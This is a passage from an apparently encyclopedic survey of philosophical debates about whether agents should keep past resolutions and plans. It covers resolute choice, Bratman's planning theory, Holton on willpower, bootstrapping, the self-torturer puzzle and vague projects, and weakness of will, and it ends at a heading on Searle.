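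Thoma replies that no conception of these selves makes them proper partners. If they are separate agents who live one after another, the self at *t2* never promised anything and had no say in the resolution. She is like a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break and comes back to find that his neighbour has finished the harvest without asking. The farmer may think it would be nice to return the favour, but it isn't irrational for him not to return it.

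If they are instead stages of one agent, then she has changed her mind, and people normally act on their new preferences rather than their old ones. If the neighbour helped the first farmer and then came to dislike him so much that she wanted to harvest alone, it would be bizarre for him to force his help on her. For cooperation to make sense, the later self must be close enough to the earlier one to regard the resolution as her own, but not so close that her new preferences replace the old ones. Thoma doesn't see how both could be true.

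McClennen could point out that at *t2* the viewer still thinks one episode is better than none, so she still gains from the arrangement as a whole. But the farmer who returns from his break also gains from finding his field harvested, and that doesn't make it irrational for him to keep the benefit and go home.

Both of Thoma's arguments assume that the viewer's preferences at the time are the standard of success. Thoma thinks dropping that assumption makes the puzzle easier but doesn't rescue resolute choice. Suppose the standard is instead what the viewer fundamentally wants, which her preferences may misrepresent. If these deeper desires also shift at *t2*, the same problems arise. If they favour one episode throughout, she should stop after one because that serves them best, and no theory of plans is needed to explain why. The remaining problem is how she can bring herself to stop.

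Thoma allows that such a theory would help in one case. The viewer's deeper desires might support her ranking at *t1* and her ranking at *t2* equally well. If she switches between them and chooses with foresight, she will watch nothing, although she would have done better with a stable ranking that her desires also support. A policy of sticking to one acceptable ranking would then serve her desires. In other cases, whether she should stop watching depends on what she wants, and instrumental rationality can't require her to want to finish her work. If her deeper desires favour a second episode, she has no instrumental reason to stop after the first.

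## Intentions that resist reconsideration

McClennen, Gauthier and their critics all treat *t2* as a moment when the viewer chooses whether to stop or go on. They disagree about whether she should follow her plan or her present preference. In his planning theory, Michael Bratman asks whether she has anything left to decide. She settled the question at *t1*, and a rational agent doesn't reopen a settled question without cause. On this view, the rational-choice model leaves out intention, a distinct state of mind.

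A defender of the model may reply that an intention is just the agent's strongest preference. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention about the future to "an interim report" on which act seems desirable, given what the agent now knows. If her view of the situation turns out to be wrong, she has no general reason to act on the intention. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman answers that this comparison hides what people gain by treating some questions as closed.

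### What intentions are for

Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future at all, when they could simply decide what to do when the time comes. Part of his answer is that deliberation takes time, which may be short when they have to act. People also need to coordinate with one another and with their own later acts. Bratman (1999) points out in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* that this requires them to be able to predict their own actions.

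Bratman gives the example of his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He still has to decide how to get to the airport, and his other intentions limit his options. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he plans to see an old friend that afternoon, so he doesn't weigh the limousine at all. He compares only a cab and a bus, by speed, convenience and cost. His earlier intentions act as what he calls a "filter of admissibility", determining which options he then ranks by preference.

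Suppose a man has decided to fly on Sunday, and his wife is planning to meet him when he arrives. If he kept asking himself whether to fly that day, neither of them could arrange anything around the flight. Intentions are useful only if people by default don't reconsider them, although he would have to reconsider if he learned that he couldn't fly on Sunday.

### When to reopen a question

Many cases are less clear. Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might still choose the theatre, and the thinking would be wasted. Or she might come to prefer the concert, but by too little to justify working out how to get there and whether it fits the rest of her evening. If she would gain 2 units of utility by switching but lose 3 by rethinking, she does better to see the play, even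 if she would have chosen the concert when deciding for the first time.

She can't do this calculation every time, because it would use up the time she hoped to save. Instead, people have habits of reconsidering in some circumstances and not in others. Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve a person's desires in the long run. The benefits include being reliable, since friends will go out of their way to keep a lunch date with someone who seldom cancels. Even a person with good habits will sometimes fail to reconsider when doing so would have served her better. Bratman thinks she is still reasonable not to reconsider, and that if she was also reasonable to form the intention, she is reasonable to carry it out.

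Whether an agent is rational to leave a question closed is therefore separate from which act she would rationally choose if she reopened it. The rational-choice model covers only the choice. But Bratman departs from the model less than McClennen does. A past intention affects whether the agent deliberates, but Bratman thinks that once she does, she should consider only what can still happen, as separability requires.

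A defender of the model could accept much of this by treating deliberation as one more act, which takes time and effort. The two sides disagree about a person who follows a generally good habit in a case where it leads to a worse result for her. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to moral theories that justify rules by their good results and then tell people to keep a rule even when breaking it would do more good. He called this "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman wants to avoid a similar worship of habits. He concedes that a person must reconsider her plan if it is obvious to her that changing it would be worth the trouble, unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgement. McClennen would have her stick to the plan even when the benefit of changing it is obvious, provided that the general policy of sticking to plans is beneficial.

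Given this concession, the need to save time and to coordinate doesn't explain why the viewer should stop at *t2*. She can tell without lengthy reflection that she would rather watch another episode, and she can start it with one click. Bratman's argument about habits also concerns people whose beliefs have changed while their basic desires have stayed the same, but her basic desires have shifted.

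### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

The default against reconsidering is more useful when an agent's preferences don't favour either course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses such a case, from the philosopher John Broome, to show how two defensible choices can add up to a bad result. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome assumes that submission to God and the life of one's son are such different values that the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either.

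```
home --- refuse to go ---------------- Isaac lives, trust intact
     \-- set out --- turn back ------- Isaac lives, trust damaged
                 \-- go on ----------- Abraham obeys, Isaac dies
```

Abraham may set out, since obeying is no worse than refusing. At the foot of the mountain he may turn back, since saving Isaac is still no worse than obeying. The damage to Isaac's trust doesn't change this, just as an extra $50 didn't settle the choice between the scuba holiday and the safari. So Abraham can make two permissible choices, with no change in his preferences, and end up with a result definitely worse than staying at home.

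A presumption in favour of existing intentions prevents this. Abraham set out intending to obey, and at the foot of the mountain he knows nothing that he didn't know at home. He therefore has no cause to reopen the question, and goes on. If he had decided to refuse, the same presumption would have kept him at home. Either way he avoids the journey that damages Isaac's trust for nothing. (Anyone who thinks it plainly wrong to kill Isaac rejects Broome's assumption, and on Bratman's theory an Abraham who came to see this would have to reconsider.)

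The presumption has to apply to reconsidering itself. Broome later proposed a requirement that a person who intends to do something must go on intending it unless she reconsiders, or comes to believe that she has done it or can't do it. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, tests this requirement on Paula, an example based on Sartre's torn student. In the morning she decides to join the Free French. By evening she regrets leaving her mother, reconsiders, and decides to stay. The next day she feels that she is betraying her political ideals and switches back, and she keeps switching until it is too late to do either. She reconsiders before every switch, so she never violates Broome's requirement. Altner proposes that people should reconsider in the light of new information only if that information would have changed their overall assessment when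 they first deliberated. Paula knew from the start what each choice would involve giving up, so by this test her regret does not justify reconsidering.

Abraham's case is easier for the model to accommodate than the viewer's, because he isn't acting against a preference when he goes on. A defender of the model can accept that intentions settle choices that preferences leave open, and still insist that intentions give way whenever the agent prefers something else. So the case shows that the model is incomplete, but not that its rule is wrong.

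### How it will look at the end

For temptation, Bratman adds a further condition. One of his examples, which Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, quotes, is a pianist who dines with a friend before playing at a club each night. The friend offers him good wine. Every morning the pianist prefers to refuse it, because drinking spoils his playing, but every evening at dinner he is inclined to accept. Bratman's proposal is that he should consider how he will see the matter at the end of the plan, when the performance is over. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state this no-regret condition in two parts:

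1. If the agent sticks to the resolution, she will be glad of it at plan's end.
2. If she fails to stick to it, she will regret that at plan's end.

The pianist meets both parts of the condition, and so does the viewer, who at *t3* ranks one episode and finished work above two episodes and unfinished work. The buyer of the painting does not, because once the plan is over he would rather have kept his money and wouldn't regret having kept it. Under Gauthier's test he should pay, but the no-regret condition gives him no reason to. The two tests also give different answers to the toxin puzzle. Bratman's condition therefore supports persistence for people who face temptation, but not for people whose plans were useful only while others expected them to be carried out.

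The condition's result is more doubtful in the case of the woman who asks for an epidural during labour. It supports holding out if she expects to wish afterwards that she had. Schwenkler also doubts that expected regret will help strongly tempted people much, since they are often confident that giving in will make them very happy, and are sometimes right.

It is also unclear why the viewer's attitude at *t3* should have authority over her at *t2*. Bratman at first stressed the practical need for stable intentions. According to Hinchman's *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* (2017), he later based the no-regret condition on a broader account of agential authority, meaning what makes an act truly the agent's own. He also came to suggest that rationality presses the agent to bring her present preferences into line with her plan, instead of acting against those preferences. If the viewer responds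 to this pressure, she will already prefer to stop when she does.

Gul and Pesendorfer would say that a viewer who stops already preferred to stop, once the theorist has counted the effort of resisting. On Bratman's revised view, she may really prefer the second episode, but she ought not to. He can therefore agree with the orthodox theory that rational agents don't act against their preferences. But he also requires those preferences to fit the agent's plans, whereas the orthodox model requires only that they be complete and transitive. A defender of the model will ask what justifies the extra requirement. Anyone who answers by appealing to the viewer's own standpoint must explain why her standpoint at *t2* is not the one that matters.

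### Resolutions and weakness of will

Richard Holton puts less weight on later regret and more on how a person prepares for temptation. In his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, which Schwenkler discusses, Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form to withstand desires or beliefs they expect to have later. A resolution has two parts. For example, Homer, who needs exercise, intends to run every morning and also intends not to let that intention be deflected. When the alarm goes off on Saturday, he is warm and comfortable after a draining week, and it occurs to him that he could start next weekend.

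Holton thinks that temptation often works by changing people's judgement. People tend to see value in what they expect themselves to do, so once Homer suspects that he will stay in bed, staying in bed begins to look sensible. If he reconsidered, he would probably conclude that he should stay, so he should refuse to reconsider. Holton thinks Homer needs willpower for this refusal. If Homer gets up thinking only that he has resolved to run, his run is rational, even though staying in bed would have been rational if he had reconsidered.

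Holton also departs from the traditional account of weakness of will. He defines it, in words that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* quotes, as the "unreasonable revision" of a resolution in response to the very inclinations it was meant to defeat. A viewer who changes her mind at *t2* and watches with a clear conscience isn't weak-willed in the traditional sense, since she no longer thinks that stopping would be better, but she may be on Holton's definition. He therefore has a way to fault her when the model has none. (Ordinary speakers seem to recognise both kinds of failure. The experiments in *What in the world is weakness of will?* suggest that the everyday notion is a loose cluster that depends on several factors.)

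According to *Weakness of will as intention-violation*, Holton counts a change of mind as weak only when the person should not have made it. Homer, for example, should reconsider if he has hurt his ankle. As Schwenkler notes, nobody could list all such exceptions in advance, and it is hard to tell a good excuse from a bad one while lying in a warm bed.

Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, asks why the second intention should be any safer than the first. If someone badly wants to know what happens in the next episode, that desire tempts her to reconsider her decision as much as it tempts her to keep watching. Liberman suggests that a resolution is protected by a desire not to reconsider it, which the person has for a separate reason, such as wanting to be someone who carries out her plans. *Resolution and Resolve* replies that a strong craving could overwhelm this desire too.

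Schwenkler's own objection is that people can give in to temptation without reconsidering their decision. A writer decides to finish a section of a paper by noon. He answers a few emails, fetches coffee, reads a chapter of a new book and tidies his bibliography, telling himself each time that it will only take a moment or that it helps with the paper. By noon he has written only a paragraph and a footnote. He never reconsidered his decision, so refusing to reconsider it would not have helped him.

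Even where Holton's account applies, it can make an act's rationality depend on whether the person reconsiders. Suppose two viewers made the same resolution and rank their options the same way at *t2*. One stops without reconsidering and is rational. The other reconsiders, concludes that she would do better to watch a second episode, and stops anyway. On Holton's account, she acts against her judgement at the time, and the resolution no longer justifies stopping. It is odd that a moment's thought should make the same act irrational, but Holton could say that reconsidering was itself her mistake.

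### Regret and trust

In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman argues that both Bratman and Holton misdescribe what a person needs to expect when she forms an intention. Bratman's condition should distinguish regret from disappointment. Any act can have unforeseen results, so someone can be disappointed by how a plan turned out without thinking she was foolish to carry it out. Hinchman says she must not expect to regret having relied on the intention.

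A further problem is that an agent's final attitude towards an act isn't always the one that matters. For Bratman, a plan ends at the point after which the agent's attitude towards the act won't change again. Hinchman imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents. She decides to spend a week with them first, to show them that she loves them. She expects to regret that week for the rest of her life, but this doesn't stop her from forming a perfectly good intention to spend it with them.

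Hinchman argues that Holton has the opposite problem and pays too little attention to regret. Holton imagines a perverse god who gives the necessities of life to people who intend to suffer later, when the suffering will be pointless. He thinks it would be rational in such a world to acquire a disposition not to reconsider these intentions, and then to carry them out. Hinchman objects that a person who already has the goods would feel like an idiot for going through with the suffering. She can foresee this, so she can't regard following through as rational, however useful the disposition is.

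Hinchman proposes instead that forming an intention resembles telling a story to a later self, who must still be able to make sense of it when looking back. The woman in the cult example addresses her story to someone who can still appreciate what she owed her parents, not to the person she will become. This handles the example but leaves the viewer's problem largely unsolved. At *t2* the viewer could tell herself a different story, about an afternoon on which she sensibly relaxed, and address it to someone who would approve. Hinchman concentrates on the self who forms the intention and only sketches why the self who has to act should accept its authority.

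### Whether a decision can be a reason

If a past decision can make an act rational, people may seem able to give themselves reasons just by deciding. *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality* (Cullity 2008) explains the problem with this through the example of a patient whose doctor convinces him that a drug will cure him, when in fact it will harm him. The patient has no reason to take the drug, but he reasonably believes he does and decides to take it. If decisions are reasons, he now has one. Even if that reason is too weak to matter beside the harm, it could outweigh a smaller drawback. Suppose the decision counts for 2 in favor of taking the drug, and the drug is only mildly unpleasant, which counts for 1 against. Then his belief that he should take the drug was false before he decided, and became true because he acted on it.

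Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Cullity finds it hard to accept because the reasons for deciding to take the drug are the reasons for taking it. The patient's decision was the wrong response to those reasons, so it can hardly be a new reason not to take the drug.

Bratman pressed this objection himself, and his theory tries to avoid it. He holds that intentions determine which options a person weighs, and that they have force because planning is generally useful. They don't count in favour of acts as desires and beliefs do. Holton likewise says that Homer's resolution adds nothing to the case for running, although Homer may have reasons not to reopen the question. Both need to say only that taking the drug may be rational for the patient if he has good grounds for trusting his doctor, not that he has a reason to take it.

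Broome explains how a decision could affect what is rational without being a reason. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (2005), Broome gives this requirement:

Rationality requires that (if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary to it, you intend the means).

The requirement applies to everything inside the brackets. Someone who wants to rule the world, and believes that he must commit mass murder to do it, can satisfy the requirement by giving up his ambition. It doesn't follow that he has any reason to commit murder. Broome compares a person who has reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. He could do so by eating the lunch in front of him or by killing himself, but he has no reason at all to kill himself. (Broome leaves open whether people always have a reason to be rational.)

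This avoids bootstrapping, but it doesn't make intentions stable, because the viewer can satisfy the requirement by dropping her intention to stop. Verbeek makes this complaint in *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), and Cullity's account, which adds requirements that cover a stretch of time, seems open to it too. If someone has intended all year to take a Christmas holiday, and has believed throughout that she must choose a destination by September, she is irrational if she still hasn't chosen when September comes. She violates the requirement by procrastinating, but she could satisfy it by giving up the idea of a holiday.

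Cullity allows that decisions can change people's reasons with the help of something else. A shopper already in the queue may have reason to keep the toothpaste she chose, though another brand was 5 cents cheaper, because of the trouble of going back. A traveller who can't rank Tasmania and Melbourne, and picks Tasmania, no longer has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne or to take a map of it. This could help Abraham, except that Cullity assumes the traveller's decision will lead her to go to Tasmania, while Abraham, at the foot of the mountain, is wondering whether to go through with his. A group can also have reason to abide by a decision it reached fairly, even if it decided badly, but that reason comes from the fairness.

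Verbeek accepts that people sometimes bootstrap reasons into existence, and thinks it harmless. In his example, a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides that Peter will get it if a coin lands heads and Jane if it lands tails. It lands tails, and she now has a strong reason to give the treat to Jane. Broome suggested to him that she has this reason because Peter would have had the treat if the coin had landed heads. Verbeek answers that this is true only because of her decision. He is right that her decision made the difference, but it did so because it was part of a fair procedure, so Cullity can accept the example without agreeing that a decision is ever a reason by itself.

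Verbeek's main case is closer to the coffee break. Ulysses is walking home to dinner with Penelope and will pass a bar called the Sirens. He expects that when his friends call out from the bar, he will prefer to join them. He decides now to go home, because he doubts that his preference outside the bar will reflect the merits of the two evenings as well as his present one does. The decision gives him reason to disregard the later preference. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but expects to seek their company in a few years. Mark has no reason to think his older self will judge badly, so he shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life.

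Govert den Hartogh, whose view Verbeek largely accepts in the case of Ulysses, compares the authority of an earlier decision to that of a doctor. A patient follows the doctor's orders because the doctor is better placed to judge, and stops following them if he has good reason to doubt that. If the viewer sees her afternoon more clearly at *t1* than at *t2*, she has a good reason to stop after one episode. But her resolution is then evidence about what would be best for her, and Hedden could agree with that. He thinks her resolution binds her no more than a friend's would, but a sensible friend's opinion is evidence too. And if she is calm at *t2*, remembers why she resolved to stop, and has no reason to distrust her new preference, she has no more reason to defer to her earlier self than Mark will have at sixteen.

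## Judging whole activities rather than single acts

McClennen, Bratman and Holton look for a justification for a single act, such as stopping after one episode, when the agent would rather do something else. Sergio Tenenbaum, Diana Raffman and Luca Ferrero think it is already a mistake to judge people one act at a time, as the rational-choice model requires. People pursue activities that take months or years, and a series of acts can be foolish as a whole even if no single act is. In the best-known case for this view, the agent's preferences never shift, so there is no temptation in the earlier sense.

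### A thousand small steps

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994) describes a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out and compare different settings. He then returns to the setting he was on and either stays there or moves up by one. He gets $10,000 for each move up, and he can never move back down.

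At setting 0, moving to 1 would bring him $10,000 and feel no different, so he prefers 1 to 0. He prefers 2 to 1 for the same reason, and so on up the dial. At 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. His preferences therefore form a loop, where "≺" means that he prefers the setting on the right:

0 ≺ 1 ≺ 2 ≺ … ≺ 999 ≺ 1,000 ≺ 0.

Transitive preferences could not form such a loop. Since he prefers each setting to the one before it, transitivity would require him to prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0.

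The owner of the Christmas ornaments also had preferences that formed a loop, but it cost her only a few dollars. Unlike the viewer in the coffee break, the self-torturer has the same preferences throughout, and he knows from the start where they lead. Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. One more bite of food gives pleasure and doesn't visibly change a person's figure, but a great many bites will.

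According to the rational-choice model, the man is irrational before he touches the dial, because his preferences are intransitive. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that this verdict needs an explanation, since it seems sensible both to accept a large sum for a barely noticeable difference in pain and to refuse any sum for a life of agony.

They also think it matters whether an offer is part of a series. Suppose Barry has chronic back pain, as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer ought to stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse. Barry should surely take the money, but the self-torturer should at some point refuse the same bargain. It is hard to reconcile both judgements with the model. The self-torturer can turn down every later offer, so it is hard to see why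 the prospect of those offers should count against accepting this one.

### Writing a book

Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the self-torturer's case by saying that he has a vague project, one he does not complete at any definite moment. He wants a life relatively free of pain, and no single turn of the dial prevents him from having one. Their more familiar example is writing a book, which has five features.

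1. Finishing the book takes many separate acts of work.
2. Skipping any one of them would not have stopped the writer from finishing.
3. On many occasions she would prefer to do something else, since this bit of work is so unlikely to make the difference.
4. If she had done something else every time she preferred to, she would not have written the book.
5. She would rather work at every opportunity than never write the book.

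(They admit that the fifth is stronger than they need, since working at every opportunity might make life miserable.)

Suppose the writer is reading the newspaper on a Sunday afternoon. At four o'clock she considers reading one more article but goes back to work, only because she wants to finish her book. Years later she realises that she could have read the article and still finished. She is unlikely to regret having worked, and Tenenbaum and Raffman think she was not irrational to do so.

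Buying milk on the way home is different from writing. A commuter who passes seven shops need not stop at any particular one, but once he has passed six he must stop at the seventh. A writer never reaches a point where the whole project depends on one choice, but the viewer in the coffee break reaches one after the first episode, when her afternoon's work depends on what she does next. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account therefore does not show that she should stop, although it would apply if she were letting the show run on a minute at a time.

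They propose that a vague project brings one requirement and many permissions. The requirement is the ordinary one to take the necessary means to one's ends, but it applies to the whole period in which the writer works on her book. The permissions apply at particular moments, and allow her to work on the book even when another act, considered by itself, would better satisfy her preferences. She has to use these permissions often enough to meet the requirement. The permissions have limits. For example, she may not stay at her desk while someone she loves is in a burning building, or spend her last hours typing if she has no hope of finishing.

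If she uses the permissions too rarely, she will have been irrational over those years, though perhaps not at any moment in them. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality". They can therefore reject the model's rule for single acts without relying on McClennen's idea that a plan can bind her, or on any standard beyond her own ends.

The self-torturer has a second vague project, which is to make enough money. If he refuses every offer, he fails at that project, and if he accepts every offer, he fails to live without serious pain. He is rational if he stops at a point that is acceptable on both counts. Barry gets only one offer, and accepting it doesn't threaten his hopes of a bearable life, so he isn't rationally permitted to refuse it.

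The self-torturer doesn't need a plan either. Suppose he means to stop at 25, but goes on to 26 and then stops. He has more money and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. Bratman answers that someone who abandons his plan at 25 should expect to go all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person has every reason to expect to stop earlier, because 1,000 is plainly unacceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tenenbaum later built a general theory of instrumental rationality around such permissions in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020).

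Portmore similarly argues in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that moving up could serve the man's preferences better at every step, yet at some steps not be what he ought to do.

### Activities that need a grasp of the whole

A writer can choose which afternoons to work, but some activities also need their parts to fit together. If a builder stops before placing the keystone of an arch, the arch collapses. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, argues that people can carry out such activities only by keeping the whole activity in mind and taking the next step it requires.

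Ferrero compares extended activities, such as conversations, with two simpler ways of getting somewhere. A bacterium that always moves towards more glucose will reach the source without ever aiming at it. A driver may compare two highways to the same city and choose one, but after that she only has to stay in her lane and follow the traffic. Nobody can hold a conversation by responding only to the latest remark. Each remark has to fit what the speakers have already said and where the argument is heading, and a speaker sometimes has to take back an earlier claim. If twelve people each read out one sentence of a paragraph, they are only reciting an argument that its writer has already worked out.

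Ferrero argues that McClennen understates the value of being able to act on past decisions. For McClennen, a resolute dieter gets the same result as one who hides the cake, but with less effort. Ferrero thinks this ability lets people do things they otherwise couldn't do at all. Incentives might get a person's later self to go through the motions of a conversation, but that self wouldn't be taking part because it understood where the conversation was going.

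This explains well why people need to do more than react to their surroundings, but it is less of a problem for the rational-choice model than it may seem. A speaker who understands the argument will usually prefer the remark that fits it, and the model allows her preferences to take any amount of the future into account. Ferrero also requires that she can expect to keep finding the activity worth doing. The viewer has difficulty because by *t2* she no longer ranks stopping first.

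### Courses that defeat themselves

Chrisoula Andreou requires less loyalty to plans than Bratman does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreou writes that rationality requires people to avoid self-defeating behaviour, and favours keeping an earlier intention only when abandoning it would be self-defeating. Abraham at the foot of the mountain would have to keep his intention, because turning back would leave him worse off than if he had never set out. A self-torturer who planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26 did not need to keep to his plan, because going one step further was not self-defeating.

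It is hard to say why going to 1,000 is self-defeating. The man's preferences form a loop, so for every setting, including the comfortable ones, there is another he prefers. At 25, for example, he would rather be at 26. The fact that he could have had something he preferred therefore doesn't distinguish a sensible place to stop from a terrible one. This is one difficulty with the obvious explanation, that a series of individually rational choices leads him to something that serves his preferences worse than the setting he started from. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, calls that a very misleading way to describe the puzzle.

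Andreou's solution in *Choosing Well* (2023) is that people appraise outcomes as well as compare them, and may find some outcomes in a preference loop acceptable and others unacceptable. At setting 25, the self-torturer has $250,000 and feels fine. He finds this acceptable, though he prefers setting 26. He finds setting 1,000 unacceptable. If he ends up there when he could have stopped at 25, he has failed by a standard of his own that his preferences between pairs of settings don't capture.

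A defender of the model could say that these appraisals belong in the man's ranking. If he ranks every acceptable setting above every unacceptable one, at least one step takes him from an acceptable setting to one he ranks lower, and he should refuse that step. The man will object that he can't find any such step, so the dispute is then about whether it exists.

### Whether the preferences are at fault

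The defender can argue that if $10 million is too little for the whole climb from 0 to 1,000, then $10,000 can't have been enough for every one of the thousand steps. This assumes that the pain of the steps adds up to the pain of the climb, which is a natural assumption.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, develops a defence of this kind for steps that the man can just about feel. Suppose each $10,000 is worth 5 to him, and the pain at setting *x* costs him *x*²/4. (Elson uses a different curve, which also makes 10 the best setting.)

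| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 45 | 20.25 | 24.75 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 11 | 55 | 30.25 | 24.75 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 150 | 225 | −75 |

He would gain 5 and lose 5.25 by going from 10 to 11, so he should stop at 10. His preferences are transitive, and following the model leads him to the right choice.

A real person couldn't say that 10 was exactly the best setting. Elson compares this to the sorites, the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but if it never did, five grains would be a heap. Most theories of vagueness imply that one grain sometimes does make the difference, though either we can't know which or there is no fact about which. Elson argues that, similarly, moving up a setting is not always better. Low settings are clearly too low and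 high ones clearly too high, and between them is a zone in which any setting might be the best. If the man stops outside that zone, he has definitely missed the best outcome, so he should stop somewhere inside it, and he needs no special permission to do so.

Elson treats projects such as writing a book in a similar way. The example is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before dark. Suppose a cairn takes exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 to him. Each stone takes half an hour, in which he could have watched television worth 4 to him, and he has ten hours. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then build, which leaves him 140 better off than if he had watched all day. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague when he should start, but it doesn't follow that he should never start.

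*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) raises a different objection by suggesting that such aims are graded rather than vague. It would be strange for a writer to aim at a book that meets some vague standard of "good enough". If she simply wants the book to be better, most afternoons of work will improve it a little, and she can weigh that improvement against another newspaper article. This seems right for many books, but less so for a thesis that only has to pass.

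Elson's defence implies that at setting 30 in the table, the man should refuse the next step even if it were the only offer he would ever get, because he would lose 15.25 and gain 5. Tenenbaum and Raffman, by contrast, judged that Barry should take the money. Anyone who accepts Elson's defence has to say that a barely perceptible increase in pain matters more to someone who is already in pain, which is plausible for severe pain but less so for a mild backache.

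Risk makes the problem harder. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a fatal cancer, however many the smoker has had before. One cigarette hardly matters, but 100,000 of them bring the risk to about 63 per cent. If she enjoys each cigarette as much as the last, her choice is essentially the same every time. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that, if her preferences are stable and she isn't indifferent, her only rational options under the model are to smoke always or never. Yet smoking a few and then quitting seems reasonable. A defender of the model can answer that people's enjoyment does change, but that doesn't explain why someone whose enjoyment stayed the same would be irrational to quit.

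Elson leaves open what to say if the man really can't feel the steps. Tenenbaum and Raffman show that the steps must be detectable in some way. If he could never tell two neighbouring settings apart, even by comparing each with a third, 0 would feel the same as 1,000. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest letting him label the pain at each setting over many trials. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent, which is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, not what he would say on other occasions. But he will wear the device for the rest of his life, so those other occasions should matter to him.

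The defender has a good answer to Quinn's original case. When the man prefers to go one more step, he overlooks a small, lasting harm, and he would do better to correct the preference than to act against it. The answer is weaker for the smoker, because her next cigarette carries the same tiny risk as her first.

### Knowing when to stop

Tenenbaum and Raffman do not specify how many permissions a person must use. The writer has to work often enough to finish an acceptable book without unduly damaging her other projects. They deny that there is a best point at which to trade one project against another. If two projects prove incompatible, she must revise at least one, but instrumental reasoning may not determine which. White (2017) considers both their account and the plan-based solutions incomplete in important ways.

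On this view, it isn't mysterious how people know when to stop. Someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web could always surf for one more second and still finish the memo. People usually just stop while they still have enough time.

But many people don't, like the writer who lost his morning to emails and coffee without ever reconsidering his decision to write. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, he went wrong by wasting the morning, even if no single interruption was a mistake. But this gives him little help at half past ten, when their view allows him either to go back to work or to answer another email. A plan to start at eleven would give him a definite answer. Tenenbaum and Raffman can recommend such a plan as useful, as long as they don't call him irrational for starting at five past eleven.

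Philosophers have given procrastination less attention than weakness of will, perhaps because they took procrastination to be a form of weakness of will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Stroud argues that it often isn't, since some procrastinators neither act against their better judgement nor abandon a resolution. Procrastination also doesn't require a conflict between people. Andreou argues that even a perfectly united community could ruin its own health through pollution, because one more day of a polluting luxury never does noticeable harm.

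Procrastination also makes precommitment less reliable. A woman who keeps putting off saving for retirement could have her employer deduct the money automatically. If she doesn't, an observer may conclude that she never cared about retirement. Andreou replies that suitable precommitment devices can be hard to find or set up. The woman can also put off looking for one, which Andreou calls "second-order procrastination".

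## Why a decision does not carry itself out

The writer who lost his morning to emails and coffee preferred all along to work on his paper, but he didn't. His preferences didn't shift like the viewer's or form a loop like the self-torturer's. Some critics think failures like his point to a problem in the rational-choice model itself. Its defenders rank the acts open to a person and assume she will perform the one she chooses.

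### Acting against one's own judgement

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare denied that anyone ever freely does one thing while judging another to be better, which is weakness of will in the traditional sense rather than Holton's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains that, for Hare, a judgement about what one ought to do must answer the question "What shall I do?" On his view, the answer is a command to oneself, such as "Let me stop now", and nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it when she can. A viewer who goes on watching therefore either can't stop or doesn't really think she ought to. If she says she ought to, she may mean only that other people would say so.

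J. L. Austin wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". In his example, an ice-cream dessert is served at a college dinner, divided into one portion for each person, and he takes two. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch the food or lose control of himself.

Donald Davidson was certain that people act against their better judgement, but he saw that two attractive principles seem to rule it out:

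1. If someone wants to do A more than B, and believes she is free to do either, she will do A intentionally if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If she judges that A would be better than B, she wants to do A more than B.

The first principle is close to the rational-choice model taken as a description of behaviour. Davidson kept both principles. He argued that the weak-willed person judges only that A is better *all things considered*, a judgement about what her reasons favour. She need not have judged outright that A is better. The viewer could therefore think that everything she has considered favours stopping, without concluding that stopping is better.

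This account fits someone who never quite makes up her mind, but it works less well for a man who concludes outright that he should get up and then turns over and reads the news on his phone. He seems to have finished reasoning before he failed to act.

### Searle's three gaps

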